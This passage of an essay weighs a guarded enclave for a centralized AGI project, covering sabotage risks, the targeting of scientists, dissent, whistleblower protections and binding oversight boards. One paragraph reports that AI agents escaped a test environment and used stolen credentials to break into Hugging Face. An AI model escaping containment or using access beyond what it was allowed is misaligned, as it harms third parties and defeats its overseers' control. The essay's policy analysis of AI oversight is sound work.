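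Judging by history, sabotage is a more plausible threat than open attack. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked China's weapons base in Qinghai, though its staff feared they would. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. But Iraq, Syria and Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China can. Sabotage is much easier to imagine between nuclear powers, because the attacker can deny it and the victim may blame faulty equipment.

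The fence itself may also not be what causes the alarm, since China would have the same reason to worry about superintelligence built in a San Francisco office. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that spying on most AI companies now takes only an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program, and an enclave would close off that easy access. A rival that could no longer read the researchers' messages would have to guess how close they were to superintelligence, and would have fewer quiet ways to interfere. This could push it toward cruder measures or a faster program of its own, a risk the break-even model leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, so that states don't have to rely on spies.

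### Researchers as targets

They also recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger large populations. An enclave would undo part of this benefit by moving researchers, and perhaps their families, next to the data centers.

A state may target scientists themselves. Israel did so on June 13, 2025, when it opened its air war on Iran partly by killing nuclear scientists. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that the campaign killed at least 14 of them. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy agency, who had survived a car bomb in 2010.

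The killings don't clearly count against an enclave, since many of the scientists died at home in Tehran. Living among millions of civilians did not protect them, because Israel knew their addresses, and some of their relatives died with them. A guarded compound would have protected better against the bombers and gunmen who killed several Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2020, but it would be worse against missiles because an attacker would need only one address. In peacetime, American or Chinese researchers are more likely to face bombers and gunmen than missiles, and a government could reduce that danger by giving a few people bodyguards. Housing several hundred researchers in one place would be most dangerous in a war, when a rival would have the least to lose by attacking them.

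### Dissent behind a fence

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said, without giving details, that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

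The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Outsiders can't judge whether the three revealed too much without seeing what they revealed.

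An enclave would make disputes like this harder to judge and more dangerous for the people who raise them. The three researchers could publish a letter and talk to reporters, but either might be a crime in a project that classified its methods. A dissenter who lost a clearance would also lose the job, access to the evidence, and probably the house. The Franck Report came from scientists who lived in an ordinary city, while the victims of the Qinghai purge were cut off from almost anyone who could help.

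*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* contains the most detailed plan for protecting dissent in such a project, although its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether the government should start one. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. An emergency channel would work like the system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

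Staff could object through a separate channel, using a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each objection as well as record it. Hastings-Woodhouse would also change whistleblower law. One existing statute protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult to prove about a model that has not yet done anything. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

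Technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project could not move to its next stage without a positive argument that doing so was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse permission to train a new model or to give an AI system more authority.

The board's power to refuse is essential. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee could only advise, and President Truman ordered the work to continue three months later. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. A board with binding authority would be harder to ignore, but its members would also need clearances, which the government they oversaw could revoke. Congress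 could reduce that danger by letting a court review any revocation. It could also let outside evaluators such as METR work on the site and report to Congress without the project's permission.
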